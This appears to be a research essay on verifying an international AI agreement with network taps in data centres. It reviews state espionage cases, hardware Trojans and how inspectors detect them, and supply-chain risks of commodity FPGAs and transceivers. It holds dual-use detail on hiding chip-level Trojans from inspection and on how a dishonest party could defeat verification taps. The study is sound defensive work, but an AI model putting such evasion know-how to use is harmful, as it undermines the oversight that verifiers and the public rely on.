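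Gellman relied on documents and unnamed US officials, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekeus did not believe it. He said that the relays stood in the open and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents constantly took them apart and would have spotted anything that did not belong. This is a serious objection because Ekeus ran the commission, but a radio relay consists largely of antennas and receivers, so an extra one may not have looked out of place.

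The United States has confirmed a separate operation. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, describe how inspectors carried off-the-shelf receivers to capture the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this one and wanted it, because it helped them find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. But Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States passed on only the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The first newspaper reports said that the information had helped the United States choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998.

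Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and stopped the monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December strikes, so the reports of spying did not end the inspections. But the spying made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Arms Control Today wrote that UNSCOM's credibility might be beyond repair. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that in March 1999 a UN panel recommended even more intrusive monitoring, but wanted the UN to use its own employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

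US officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, but had gone ahead because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely. This is how a covert adversary reasons, and here the reasoning favoured cheating. Much of the loss from exposure also fell on UNSCOM, which lost its standing, while the United States kept what it had learned. A verification scheme that relies on the fear of exposure has to make sure that the state responsible bears the loss.

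The State Department's spokesman argued that Iraq set no precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. A state that joined an AI agreement freely could withdraw if it found a hidden antenna, so a spying state would have more to lose if it were caught. But the Iraq case is evidence against the hope that an international body could supply taps that both sides trust. UNSCOM was an international body, but it depended on one government's engineers for equipment that its own staff did not fully understand.

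### Accusations without proof

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. The United States had lifted its block on sales of the chip about two weeks before. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions calls by US lawmakers to build tracking functions into exported chips. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* reports that the regulator also said American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. Neither the lawmakers' calls nor the unnamed experts' remarks show that any H20 contained such functions. Nvidia denied having backdoors, and in August it also denied that its chips contain "kill switches", according to Sun's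 *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips* (2025).

Western governments have acted on suspicion too. In November 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds, without having to show that anyone had tampered with a particular device. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people, that US experts had taken apart Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. The two people did not name the manufacturers or say how many inverters were affected. The devices could be backdoors or undocumented maintenance features.

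These disputes matter for taps even if every accusation is false. The Chinese regulator treated American interest in location tracking, which some researchers want for verification, as a reason to distrust the chip. A government that wanted an excuse to leave an agreement could similarly claim that a foreign tap contained a backdoor, and the supplier would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Which stages have states used most?

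In publicly known cases, states have mostly controlled the vendor, altered software, or gained access to finished equipment during delivery or maintenance. The CIA and the BND's control of a vendor lasted the longest and reached the most customers. Intercepting equipment during delivery may well account for more separate operations, since the NSA described it as routine, but nobody outside the agency knows how many there were. None of the confirmed cases involved altering a chip's silicon.

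These cases are not a fair sample. Leaks exposed Crypto AG and the NSA's interdiction, officials talked about the relays in Iraq, and the pagers became public knowledge when Israel detonated them. Only Juniper found the tampering by examining its own product, and it did this by reading source code. No buyer in the confirmed cases both found the change by inspecting the hardware and made it public, although Iran might have done so with the pagers given a few more weeks. A change to silicon that no insider disclosed would probably still be secret.

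The sample also leans towards the United States, because unusually many American secrets have reached the press. American agencies appear in four of the six cases in the table, but this isn't evidence that China or Russia tampers less. The time an operation stayed hidden is known only if the operation has ended, so the typical operation may last longer than the table suggests.

Another possible explanation for the lack of confirmed chip-level attacks is that states had easier options. An agency that can buy the vendor or open the equipment to tamper with it has little reason to bribe a chip designer. If a treaty blocked those options with guarded transport and trusted assembly, the same agency might decide that attacking the chip was worth the effort.

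## Can tampering inside a chip be found?

A state that had lost its easier options would probably tamper with the chip itself only if it expected inspectors to miss the change. Inspectors can find many such changes, including some that affect only a handful of cells among a million. But the most reliable method destroys the chip and requires a trusted design to compare it with.

### How a change gets into a chip

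A chip's design goes through several forms. Engineers first describe what the circuit should do in a language that resembles program code. Software translates this description into a list of logic gates, the small circuits that compute operations like "and" and "or". Other software then places the gates and draws the wires between them. The result is the layout, a plan of every transistor and its connections. The foundry (the factory that makes the chip) turns the layout into masks, which it uses as stencils to print the circuit onto silicon layer by layer. Each finished piece of silicon is a die.

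If the seller of a ready-made circuit block hides a Trojan in it, every later step will reproduce the Trojan. An altered design tool can add one when it translates the engineers' code into gates, leaving the code itself clean. A foundry can add or replace gates in the layout, or change the chemistry of the silicon without altering the layout. Someone at the packaging plant can put a different die into a genuine-looking case.

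Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the layout files can tamper with a chip at the foundry stage without the foundry's cooperation. That person could be an employee, or a hacker who breaks into the site where customers upload their designs. The normal production line then carries out the change without anyone else knowing, much as happened with Juniper's firmware.

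*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the US standards institute NIST, ranks groups of attackers on a scale from 0 to 10. If the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines the purchased blocks, conspire to insert a Trojan, the threat scores 10. Without the manufacturer it drops to 8, and without the designer to 6. The scores show only the order of the groups, not how much worse one is than another. The paper also singles out the testing stage, because a corrupt tester can let infected chips through.

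They consider the designer the strongest attacker because a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that rarely occurs by chance. A manufacturer, they argue, has to add extra hardware, which is easier to detect. The argument about manufacturers is weaker, since researchers had shown more than ten years earlier that a foundry can insert a Trojan without adding any. A score of 10 is also quite realistic for a state, which can put pressure on every company involved if they are all on its territory.

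### Two demonstrations

Transistors work because the foundry mixes traces of other elements, called dopants, into the silicon. One type of dopant supplies extra electrons and the other leaves a shortage of them, and the arrangement of the two types determines how a transistor behaves. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014, first presented in 2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed swapping the dopant type in a few existing transistors. The swap can, for instance, make a gate output 1 whatever its inputs are, without adding components or moving wires. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* quotes the team's claim that the Trojan resists both fine optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip", one known to be good.

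The team tried the idea on the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. If some of a generator's internal bits never change, its output can still look random, but an attacker who knows the fixed bits has far fewer possibilities to try. The damage resembles that of the Dual EC backdoor.

They also altered an encryption circuit so that its power consumption revealed the key. According to *CRESS* (2026), which scores attacks of this kind by difficulty, a foundry would have to change only one mask or layer, but it would first have to locate the right gates, and reading the leak takes special equipment. Those obstacles are smaller for a network tap than for most devices, because the prover supplies the tap's electricity and could measure it continuously. If a change like this got into the chip that holds the verifier's signing key, the prover might be able to copy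 the key.

The other landmark paper, *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), from the University of Michigan, overcame a trade-off that had favoured inspectors. A Trojan with an elaborate trigger needs extra circuitry, which images or power measurements can reveal. A Trojan with no trigger can be very small, but it is always on, so testing the chip's behaviour will expose it. The A2 Trojan is both small and dormant because its trigger is analogue. The trigger stores a little electric charge whenever a chosen signal switches, and sets off the attack only once enough charge has built up. Ordinary use hardly ever builds up enough charge, but an attacker can do it deliberately.

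### Testing a chip from the outside

The cheapest check is functional testing. Testers feed the chip inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. This finds Trojans that are always active, but a tester can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs. If a Trojan waits for one particular pattern of 64 bits, there are

2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19

patterns to try, and a tester who tries a billion a second needs about 585 years to go through them all. Even accidental faults get past factory tests. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) puts the number of defective computing chips that escape these tests at ten or more times the industry's targets, for every type of computing chip in data centres. Nobody designed those defects to hide.

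Inspectors can also measure how much power a chip draws and how long signals take to cross it, because added circuitry uses current and can slow down the wires it connects to. But untampered chips from the same production run also differ slightly, and a Trojan that alters only a few gates among a million may well be too small to stand out from that variation. Dorschel and colleagues recommend functional and electrical tests for every chip, because these tests are inexpensive and do no damage, but only as an addition to physical inspection.

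Infrared imaging shows part of the inside of a chip without opening it. Infrared light with wavelengths above roughly one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) passes through silicon, so a suitable camera can photograph the circuit through the back of the die. The smallest chip in the Bochum study described below has 1.47 million cells, its basic building blocks, in 0.96 square millimetres, so an average cell is about 0.8 micrometres across, less than one wavelength. An ordinary infrared image can therefore show the size of the die and the arrangement of its larger blocks, which makes it a good check against a crudely swapped die, but it cannot show whether somebody has exchanged one cell for another.

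X-rays can resolve much finer detail, but Dorschel and colleagues note that high-resolution X-ray imaging has so far needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) describes a way to look for dormant Trojans by using a laser to image the logic states inside a chip.

### Taking the chip apart

Inspectors usually need a scanning electron microscope to see individual cells. It forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons over a surface. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) is the best-documented trial of this method, carried out by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Bochum and Louvain with help from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office.

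The team had the design files for four chips that Moos had designed as a doctoral researcher, as well as the chips themselves. Each chip came from a different manufacturing generation, labelled in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Moos altered the design files because nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. If the file shows an empty filler cell where the chip has a working one, comparing them reveals the same mismatch as a real Trojan would. Moos made ten changes per chip, 40 in about 3.4 million cells, and the colleagues searching for them did not know what or where they were.

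The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They took several thousand pictures, and software stitched them together and lined them up with the layout. The software looked for added cells by checking for electrical contacts, visible as bright dots, where the layout had only filler. It looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout.

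| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues' method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
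| False alarms with that method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. It found three of the six replaced cells, but that sample is too small to estimate a detection rate precisely. The result is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 88%.

The search for added cells produced another 21 false alarms, which brings the total to 517. That is few enough, out of 3.4 million cells, for an analyst to recheck each one. But on the 28 nm chip, only seven of the 367 cells the software flagged were real changes. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. Hidden cells are awkward between rival states, because they leave open whether the supplier tampered with the chip. The researchers expect a clean room and a microscope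 made for chip imaging to help.

The chips were also small. At the speed the team achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope working continuously would need about five months to cover a 100 square millimetre die. Several microscopes working on separate dies or areas would shorten this, so a well-funded state could largely solve the problem by buying more of them.

Three years later, Dorschel and colleagues searched the same pictures with a different method. They averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to work out where its contacts should be, then checked whether another type fitted each cell better than the one named in the layout. This found all 24 replaced cells. False alarms were a serious problem only for the 65 nm chip, where bright flaws in the pictures looked like contacts. The team suggests using the old and new methods together.

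Dorschel and colleagues also found that, in all four generations, some cells that do different things look the same, or almost the same, from behind. Puschner and colleagues had chosen the replacements at random, but a real attacker would choose them carefully. The new method could not tell apart five pairs of cells in the 28 nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues then designed, but did not manufacture, a processor in which swapping a handful of such cells disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs away from protected data. Sharper pictures would not solve this, because the cells' contacts are in the same places. They expect the problem to be worse in chips with features finer than 28 nm, though they had only one 28 nm chip to go on.

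Designers can remedy this by leaving the look-alike cells out of the circuit, so that an attacker has nothing to swap unnoticed. On the 28 nm processor, this increased the area by only 0.013% and worsened timing by only 0.047%. But it only works for someone who commissions a new chip, because a buyer who orders a finished one has to accept whatever cells the designer used.

### Are dopant changes really invisible?

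*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that a microscope could distinguish the two types of dopant. Becker and colleagues, who had presented their Trojan a year earlier, had assumed that it could not.

Engineers already used this method, called passive voltage contrast, to find faults in chips. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface. At suitable settings, more electrons leave than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged unless new electrons flow in from the silicon below. A contact above a large conducting region gets plenty of electrons, stays at a low voltage and looks bright. A contact above a small region charges up, pulls some of the escaping electrons back and looks dark. The dopants determine how large the conducting region is, so changing them changes the contact's brightness.

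Sugawara and colleagues examined a stand-in for Becker's Trojans, a chip whose makers had used the same principle to hide its functions from copycats. It contained ten different circuits, each repeated ten times. After they had polished the chip down to its contacts, all four relevant combinations of dopants looked different from one another under the electron microscope. An optical microscope showed hardly anything.

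The drawback is that telling all four combinations apart can take four times the magnification in each direction, and so up to sixteen times as many pictures as a wiring layer needs. An encryption circuit of 15,000 gates would take an estimated 77 pictures at low magnification, but up to 1,232 at the higher one. The test chip was also from the 180 nm generation, which was already old at the time.

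*CRESS* still stated in June 2026 that electron microscopes cannot detect such dopant changes. This is wrong as a general claim, although images taken only to locate contacts, like those from Bochum, might well miss them. Voltage contrast has also been applied to smaller features. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) used it to read stored data from a 40 nm chip, a different task that depends on the same effect. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging*, presented at a conference in October 2026, describes a machine that prevents contamination by stripping and imaging a chip without exposing it to air in between.

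Dorschel and colleagues think that dopant-sensitive images could also distinguish some of the look-alike cells, but they expect good images of a whole die to be expensive and difficult to get. An attacker who relies on dopants today is therefore assuming that inspectors won't make that effort. If the inspector is a state examining a few critical chips, that assumption is riskier than it was in 2013.

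### From the destroyed chip to the one in use

Examining a chip under an electron microscope destroys it, so no chip in service has been examined this way. How much an examined chip reveals about the others depends on where the attacker intervened. If the attacker altered the masks, every chip printed with them carries the same change, and thoroughly inspecting one can expose it. But if the attacker swapped the die in only one of 150 taps, examining ten at random would have a one-in-fifteen chance of finding it.

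Infrared imaging can fill part of this gap, since inspectors can use it on every chip that leaves the back of its die accessible. To evade it, an attacker would need a substitute die that differs from the original only in small details. Making this separate version of the chip is expensive but possible for a state with the layout and access to a suitable foundry.

The other limit is that inspectors compare the chip with its original layout, which may itself contain a Trojan. Puschner and colleagues assume that the layout is free of backdoors, as do Dorschel and colleagues. If a Trojan entered the layout through the designer, a purchased block or a design tool, the chip will match the layout and pass. A golden chip made from the same layout is no better as a reference. Electron microscopy thus protects against a dishonest foundry but not against a dishonest designer, whom Rekhi and colleagues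 consider the more dangerous attacker.

### Checking the design itself

Somebody therefore has to check the design before anyone can use it as a reference. Sisejkovic and colleagues list several ways to do this. Equivalence checking tests whether two descriptions of a circuit compute the same thing, so it can expose a tool that altered the design in translation. Formal verification proves mathematically that a circuit has a certain property, such as never sending a secret key to an output, but it covers only the properties somebody thought to specify. Both methods need the design in readable form, which the companies that sell circuit blocks may not want to hand over.

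Checking a chip design takes a lot of work even when the only concern is honest mistakes. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* cites industry estimates that checking may take up 80% of the design effort, while the share of chips that work at the first attempt is the lowest since 2004.

AI could reduce this burden. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models can help engineers identify what needs protecting, plan the tests, and write the simulations and formal checks that now take much manual work. The NSF workshop report notes that AI also adds to the burden by quickly producing new designs, all of which need checking. This matters less for a tap, because the parties would want only one design and could examine it for as long as they liked.

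AI helps less when the images lack the detail needed to find a change. In 2023 the Bochum team hoped machine learning would find the three changes they had missed on the 28 nm chip, but Dorschel and colleagues later found them with fixed geometric rules and an ordinary laptop. Researchers do use machine learning to identify cells and contacts in microscope images, and it may cope better with dirt and noise. But if two cells look identical in the images, training on those images won't enable a model to tell them apart.

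Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that nobody had yet defined a formal process for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy along the whole supply chain, and they set out a research agenda for the next 10 to 15 years. In April 2026, Ilhan and colleagues proposed combining several methods and matching the effort to the importance of the chip. The chips in network taps would surely warrant the most effort, since a whole agreement would depend on so few of them.

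A rival state can compare a chip with its layout only if it can see the layout, which chip companies normally keep secret. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. Both states would then have to believe the authority's findings without seeing all the evidence. The authority would also need its own microscopes and staff, so that it doesn't depend on one government's technicians as UNSCOM did.

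## Does buying commodity hardware lower the risk?

Instead of searching a chip for tampering, a buyer can try to get one that nobody had a reason to tamper with. This is the attraction of commodity parts, ordinary products that factories already make in large numbers for other customers. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, writes that a device like the gateway needs no new supply chains and that most if not all of its components are already on the market. Written out, the argument that such parts are also safer has four steps:

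1. The maker of a part does not know which units will end up in a network tap.
2. An attacker would therefore have to alter every unit, which is costly, and some other buyer might notice.
3. The tap's builder can buy from several suppliers, so that compromising one of them is not enough.
4. An FPGA receives its function after manufacture, so the foundry cannot easily target that function.

The argument that buying commodity hardware lowers the risk is reasonably strong when the attacker is at the factory. It is weaker when the attacker gets access to the parts later, and the approach helps an American buyer more than a Chinese one.

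### A stock exchange and a German network card

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, records all traffic between traders' computers and its trading system. *Understanding an ultra-fast market through ultra-accurate time synchronization* (Lohr and Neusüß, 2019) shows passive taps on the customer links and more than 60 capture devices with over 500 ports. *The White Rabbit Story at Deutsche Börse* (Sauthoff, 2024) reports that each captured packet gets a time stamp finer than a nanosecond. The capture devices are off-the-shelf products containing an FPGA, made by the American company Arista. Arista reports that the exchange looked at several vendors, tested extensively and installed 60 units over six months.

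Cankaya treats financial markets as a precedent for monitoring among parties that distrust each other, because traders may want to hide what they do while regulators demand complete records. But the traders do not supply the taps. Deutsche Börse chose a vendor it trusted, and Arista gives six reasons for the choice, including price, precision and quick technical support, none of which concerns tampering. The devices also record packets on 10-gigabit-per-second lines instead of hashing them, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at the speeds a large data centre needs. The Deutsche Börse case is good evidence that off-the-shelf taps can record a busy network without losing packets, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk from a hostile supplier.

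A German network card built to withstand supply-chain attacks comes closer. It is made by the security company infodas, an Airbus subsidiary since 2024. According to infodas' *SDoT Secure Network Card* (2026), the card uses an FPGA that is configured in a secure environment in Germany after the chip has left the factory. The card has no firmware, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has approved it for German, EU and NATO networks up to the level "secret". In the same document, infodas warns that manufacturers can add undocumented functions to a network card, sometimes under pressure from a state, and use them to divert messages, take over the computer or destroy it. To guard against this, infodas has the circuit board made and fitted with its components in Germany, writes all the source code there, loads the configuration itself and lets outsiders evaluate the result.

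This shows that a serious security agency will accept, for sensitive work, an FPGA that is configured after manufacture. But the card is hardly a commodity. BSI's *Secure Network Card* (2016) set out a profile of requirements for such products, and in December 2024 infodas' *Protection against cyber attacks* still described the company's card as the only one that met it. The profile is restricted, so a rival state could not easily find out what the approval covers. Such a state would have little reason to rely on the approval anyway, since the German state can put pressure on a German manufacturer. The card is therefore a precedent only for a state trusting hardware for its own use.

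### Can the maker tell which units matter?

A factory with thousands of customers cannot tell from a chip where it will end up. How well this hides the taps depends on the size of the order, and for north-south links the order is small. Cankaya's 150 mid-range FPGAs for a data centre of 200,000 GPUs, plus about 300 transceivers, would cost roughly $885,000, or about 0.01% of what the data centre costs. Cankaya also uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has AI chips equivalent to about 15 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Monitoring all of them at the same rate would take

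15,000,000 ÷ 200,000 × 150 = 11,250 FPGAs

and twice as many transceivers. Nobody publishes how many mid-range and high-end FPGAs the industry makes, but Cankaya infers from revenue that it is probably a few million a year. The taps would then need about 1% of a year's output at most. The transceivers would be even less conspicuous, since Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, forecast sales of more than 20 million modules of the 800-gigabit type alone.

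The FPGAs for taps inside the data centres, however, could not be bought quietly. Cankaya's estimates for tapping storage traffic and traffic between AI chips worldwide add up to between 1.6 and 2.7 million FPGAs, which could be most of a year's production.

Even the smaller order may reveal what the chips are for. Cankaya's cost estimate is based on one AMD chip, the Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P. If a published tap design names its parts like this, a hostile state knows which model to attack, but not necessarily which units. If a government contractor then orders 11,250 of that model at once, the state can identify the units too. Buying in small lots from ordinary distributors would help, as long as nobody connects the purchases.

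An attacker who cannot single out the taps could also alter a fraction of all units and wait. Suppose that one chip in a hundred carries the change. A data centre with 150 taps will then contain at least one altered chip with a probability of

1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 78%

A dishonest prover sees every hash, so it could find that tap by checking which one leaves out specially marked packets, and could then send its secret results over that link. Picking units at random protects a verifier against someone who has tampered with a particular batch, but not against altered chips scattered through the whole market.

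### Would other buyers notice?

Altering a whole production run through its masks can cost little more than altering a single chip. The main deterrent is the risk of discovery, which grows with the number of people who own the part.

How much it grows depends on whether those people look and what they can see. Most of Crypto AG's customers missed the weakness in their machines. Researchers soon spotted the flaw in Dual EC, but Dual EC was a published standard, and the layout of a commercial FPGA is a trade secret. A Trojan that waits for a secret pattern would also lie dormant in most other buyers' equipment.

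A state may well find a whole product line worth compromising. FPGAs are used in telephone networks, stock exchanges and weapons, so a backdoor in a popular family would give access to far more than a few thousand taps. Having many customers raises both the attacker's risk and the potential gain. A state might even have such a backdoor already, built for other purposes, and need only decide to use it against an agreement.

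A state with a backdoor in commodity hardware might still decide not to use it. The rival's laboratories would take apart any tap that misbehaved, and if they found the backdoor, the state would lose its access everywhere else. An intelligence agency might reasonably save the backdoor for something more important than one data centre. But the verifier can't know what the agency has decided, and that decision could change in a crisis.

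### A short list of suppliers

Buying from several suppliers works well for splitters, which many firms make. According to figures that Cankaya cites, the phone company China Mobile alone accounts for about 200 million splitters over 2025–27. For the other optical parts, Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) describes a market with few large firms. Larger FPGAs have even fewer suppliers.

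| Part | Leading makers | What is known about the market |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre transceiver | Innolight and Eoptolink (China), Coherent and Lumentum (United States) | In 2025 Innolight had about 27% of revenue, Coherent 17% and Lumentum 6%. Chinese makers together had about 60% of revenue and nearly two-thirds of units |
| Signal processor inside the transceiver | Broadcom and Marvell (United States) | A duopoly for the fast modules that Innolight and Eoptolink make |
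| Mid-range or large FPGA | AMD and Altera (United States) | No public count of units |

Estimates of China's share differ slightly. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, puts it at 56%. Signal processors for long-distance links are no easier to diversify, because Marvell and Acacia, both American firms, dominated the market at 400 gigabits per second (Cignal AI, 2026).

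A typical fast transceiver is thus a Chinese product with an American signal processor and often American or Japanese lasers, so both rivals have been involved in making it. A buyer has to check the components as well as the brand, because three brands of transceiver may contain the same signal processor.

The concentration hurts a Chinese verifier more than an American one. If each government colludes with its domestic companies, as Cankaya assumes, an American verifier can still buy an American FPGA and a transceiver from Coherent or Lumentum, and avoid Chinese manufacturers for the main parts. A Chinese verifier monitoring American data centres can choose from many domestic transceivers, but the signal processors and the larger FPGAs come from the United States.

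Using much smaller FPGAs might lower the risk, because more companies make them, including Chinese ones such as Gowin. They could be enough if the verifier tapped each 256-chip unit separately, instead of the combined traffic where it leaves the building. A single hashing circuit of the kind Cankaya has in mind would take up roughly 1% of the KU15P and handles about 34 gigabits per second, far more than the north-south traffic of one unit. The drawback is that 200,000 GPUs would then need about 780 taps, and somebody would have to guard them all.

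Governments already worry about whole product lines in this market. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on Chinese optical transceivers. Counterpoint Research warned that Western makers could not replace the Chinese volume within one to two years, and that a shortage would leave expensive GPUs idle. Microsoft lobbied against a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. The final rules, reported in September, left transceivers out (Kwon, 2026, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*; Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*).

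The United States considered the risk serious enough to draft a ban, but still let its data centres buy the parts. A treaty's verifiers would not face the same dilemma, because they would need thousands of transceivers for the north-south taps, not millions. They could therefore be more selective and pay more for each one.

### What configuring the chip later protects

An FPGA is mostly a grid of small, identical blocks joined by switchable wires. A configuration file determines what each block computes and which wires connect. An ordinary chip leaves the foundry with its hashing circuit in a fixed place, where an attacker can alter it. On a blank FPGA, the foundry does not know which blocks will do the hashing or hold the signing key. This is valuable because, according to Sisejkovic and colleagues, most chip designers share the problem of an untrusted foundry, since few can afford their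 own factory.

The owner can also place the circuit differently in each tap, because parsing and hashing traffic at 400 gigabits per second takes less than a quarter of the KU15P by Cankaya's estimate. A Trojan at one spot in the grid would then miss the circuit about three times out of four, and would rarely hit the few wires that matter.

But parts of an FPGA are fixed at manufacture. They include the receivers for high-speed data, the port that loads the configuration, the unit that decrypts it, and the circuitry for factory tests. All traffic passes through the receivers, whatever configuration the owner loads. A Trojan there could watch for a marked packet and drop it before it reaches the hashing circuit. The attacker would not need to know where that circuit is, or even that the chip computes hashes.

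Security researchers have found serious weaknesses in these fixed parts. In 2012, researchers from Cambridge University and a London security firm reported an undocumented way into a military FPGA made by the American company Actel. They extracted a secret key that opened protected functions of the chip through its test port. The manufacturer said this was an internal test facility, disabled in the chips it shipped. Nobody showed that it was put there for spying, but that would do little to reassure a buyer worried about a state supplier.

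Starbleed, a flaw published in 2020, affects an older generation of FPGAs from Xilinx, now part of AMD. These chips can load an encrypted configuration file, which is meant to stop a thief from copying or changing the circuit. German researchers found that an attacker with access to the configuration port could use the chip to decrypt the file, and could then alter it. The flaw is in the silicon, so Xilinx could not fix chips already sold. The Virtex 7 in Deutsche Börse's capture devices belongs to the affected generation, although an attacker would still need access to the port. The newer KU15P does not have the flaw.

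Thrangrycat, disclosed in 2019, was a different weakness that came from how Cisco had used an FPGA. Many of Cisco's routers, switches and firewalls relied on an FPGA to check at start-up that their software was genuine. The FPGA loaded its configuration from a memory chip that was not adequately protected. An attacker who already had full control of the device's software could rewrite that configuration to disable the check, and the change survived a restart.

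Thrangrycat is the most instructive of these cases for network taps. Using an FPGA keeps the foundry from knowing what circuit the chip will run, but anyone who can change the configuration later can tamper with that circuit. Like Cisco's device, most large FPGAs load their circuit from memory each time they power on, so an attacker who reaches that memory in transit or during a repair doesn't need to alter the chip itself. Cankaya wants taps that nobody can reprogram in service, so the builder would have to lock an FPGA's configuration with more than the chip's own encryption.

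All three discoveries also support the idea that other buyers may notice a problem, since in each case outsiders bought a commodity product, examined it and published what they found. A chip made only for a treaty would never get that attention. But the attention can come late. Xilinx had been selling the affected chips for most of a decade before Starbleed was discovered.

### Four purchases, from glass to finished product

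"Commodity hardware" covers things as different as a piece of glass and a small computer. The grades below are rough and apply only if the verifier uses the product as sold.

| Purchase | What an attacker could make of it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bare splitter | Very little. It is fused or etched glass, without transistors or firmware | Low |
| Transceiver | It could misread or drop chosen data, or send hidden signals with its laser | Medium |
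| FPGA board | It could skip packets, falsify hashes or give away the signing key | Medium to high |
| Finished tap with an operating system and a management port | It could do all of this under remote control, and change its behaviour with a software update | High |

The transceiver's signal processor is harder to inspect than an FPGA's regular grid, but it has a narrower job and never holds the signing key. The buyer can reduce the risk by using receivers without lasers, which cannot send signals by light. This works because a tap on a passive splitter only has to receive. Cankaya estimates that receivers for one unit's storage links would cost about $20,000, compared with about $30,000 for full transceivers.

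An FPGA board comes with components the buyer may not have thought about, such as memory, power regulators and sometimes a small management processor. Buyers can avoid most of them by designing their own board around a bare FPGA, but they lose some of the convenience of buying off the shelf.

Finished taps are the most convenient option to buy but the worst one here, because many of their selling points are liabilities between rivals. One product in Cankaya's survey, the LDA NeoTap X, has 60 terabytes of built-in storage to keep evidence for financial regulators. In a data centre, that would hold about a week of north-south traffic from a unit of 256 AI chips, in readable form, inside a box that belongs to the other side. Deutsche Börse planned to send status data from its Arista devices to a database for real-time alerts. This is good engineering for an exchange, but in a treaty tap it would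 open another outgoing channel for the prover to check. Some products are more restrictive, such as the Neox taps Cankaya mentions, which have hardware that enforces one-way traffic. Even so, the best precedents for commodity taps working at scale involve the kind of product that treaty parties should be most reluctant to buy.

### Off the shelf or made to order?

The proposals are inconsistent about how much of the system builders can buy ready-made. In the system overview, Cankaya says the system requires no newly designed technology and that builders can, in principle, assemble it from off-the-shelf components. Later in the same draft, Cankaya writes that an active warden for a treaty would probably need something like a purpose-made FPGA. The most advanced active warden so far is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and nobody has built one directly in FPGA circuitry.

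Cankaya seems to use "purpose-made" for something like the infodas card, which has a special board and circuit built around an FPGA that the owner configures after manufacture. The builder could still buy that chip anonymously on the open market, but this protection ends when the chips reach the board maker, who knows exactly what they are for. From then on, the finished boards need the same guarding as any other special equipment. Most of the argument for commodity hardware would not apply to a newly designed chip, because its maker would know what every unit was for, no other customer would own one, and there would probably be a single supplier.

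The time this takes is also a problem. Cankaya wants a system that states can deploy within weeks or months using existing supply chains. BSI had to wait years for a card that met its profile, although low demand may explain some of the delay. States could shorten the wait by designing the board now and stockpiling ordinary FPGAs before they start negotiating. A chip bought before a treaty is agreed could still contain a general backdoor, but it is very unlikely to contain one designed for that treaty's taps.

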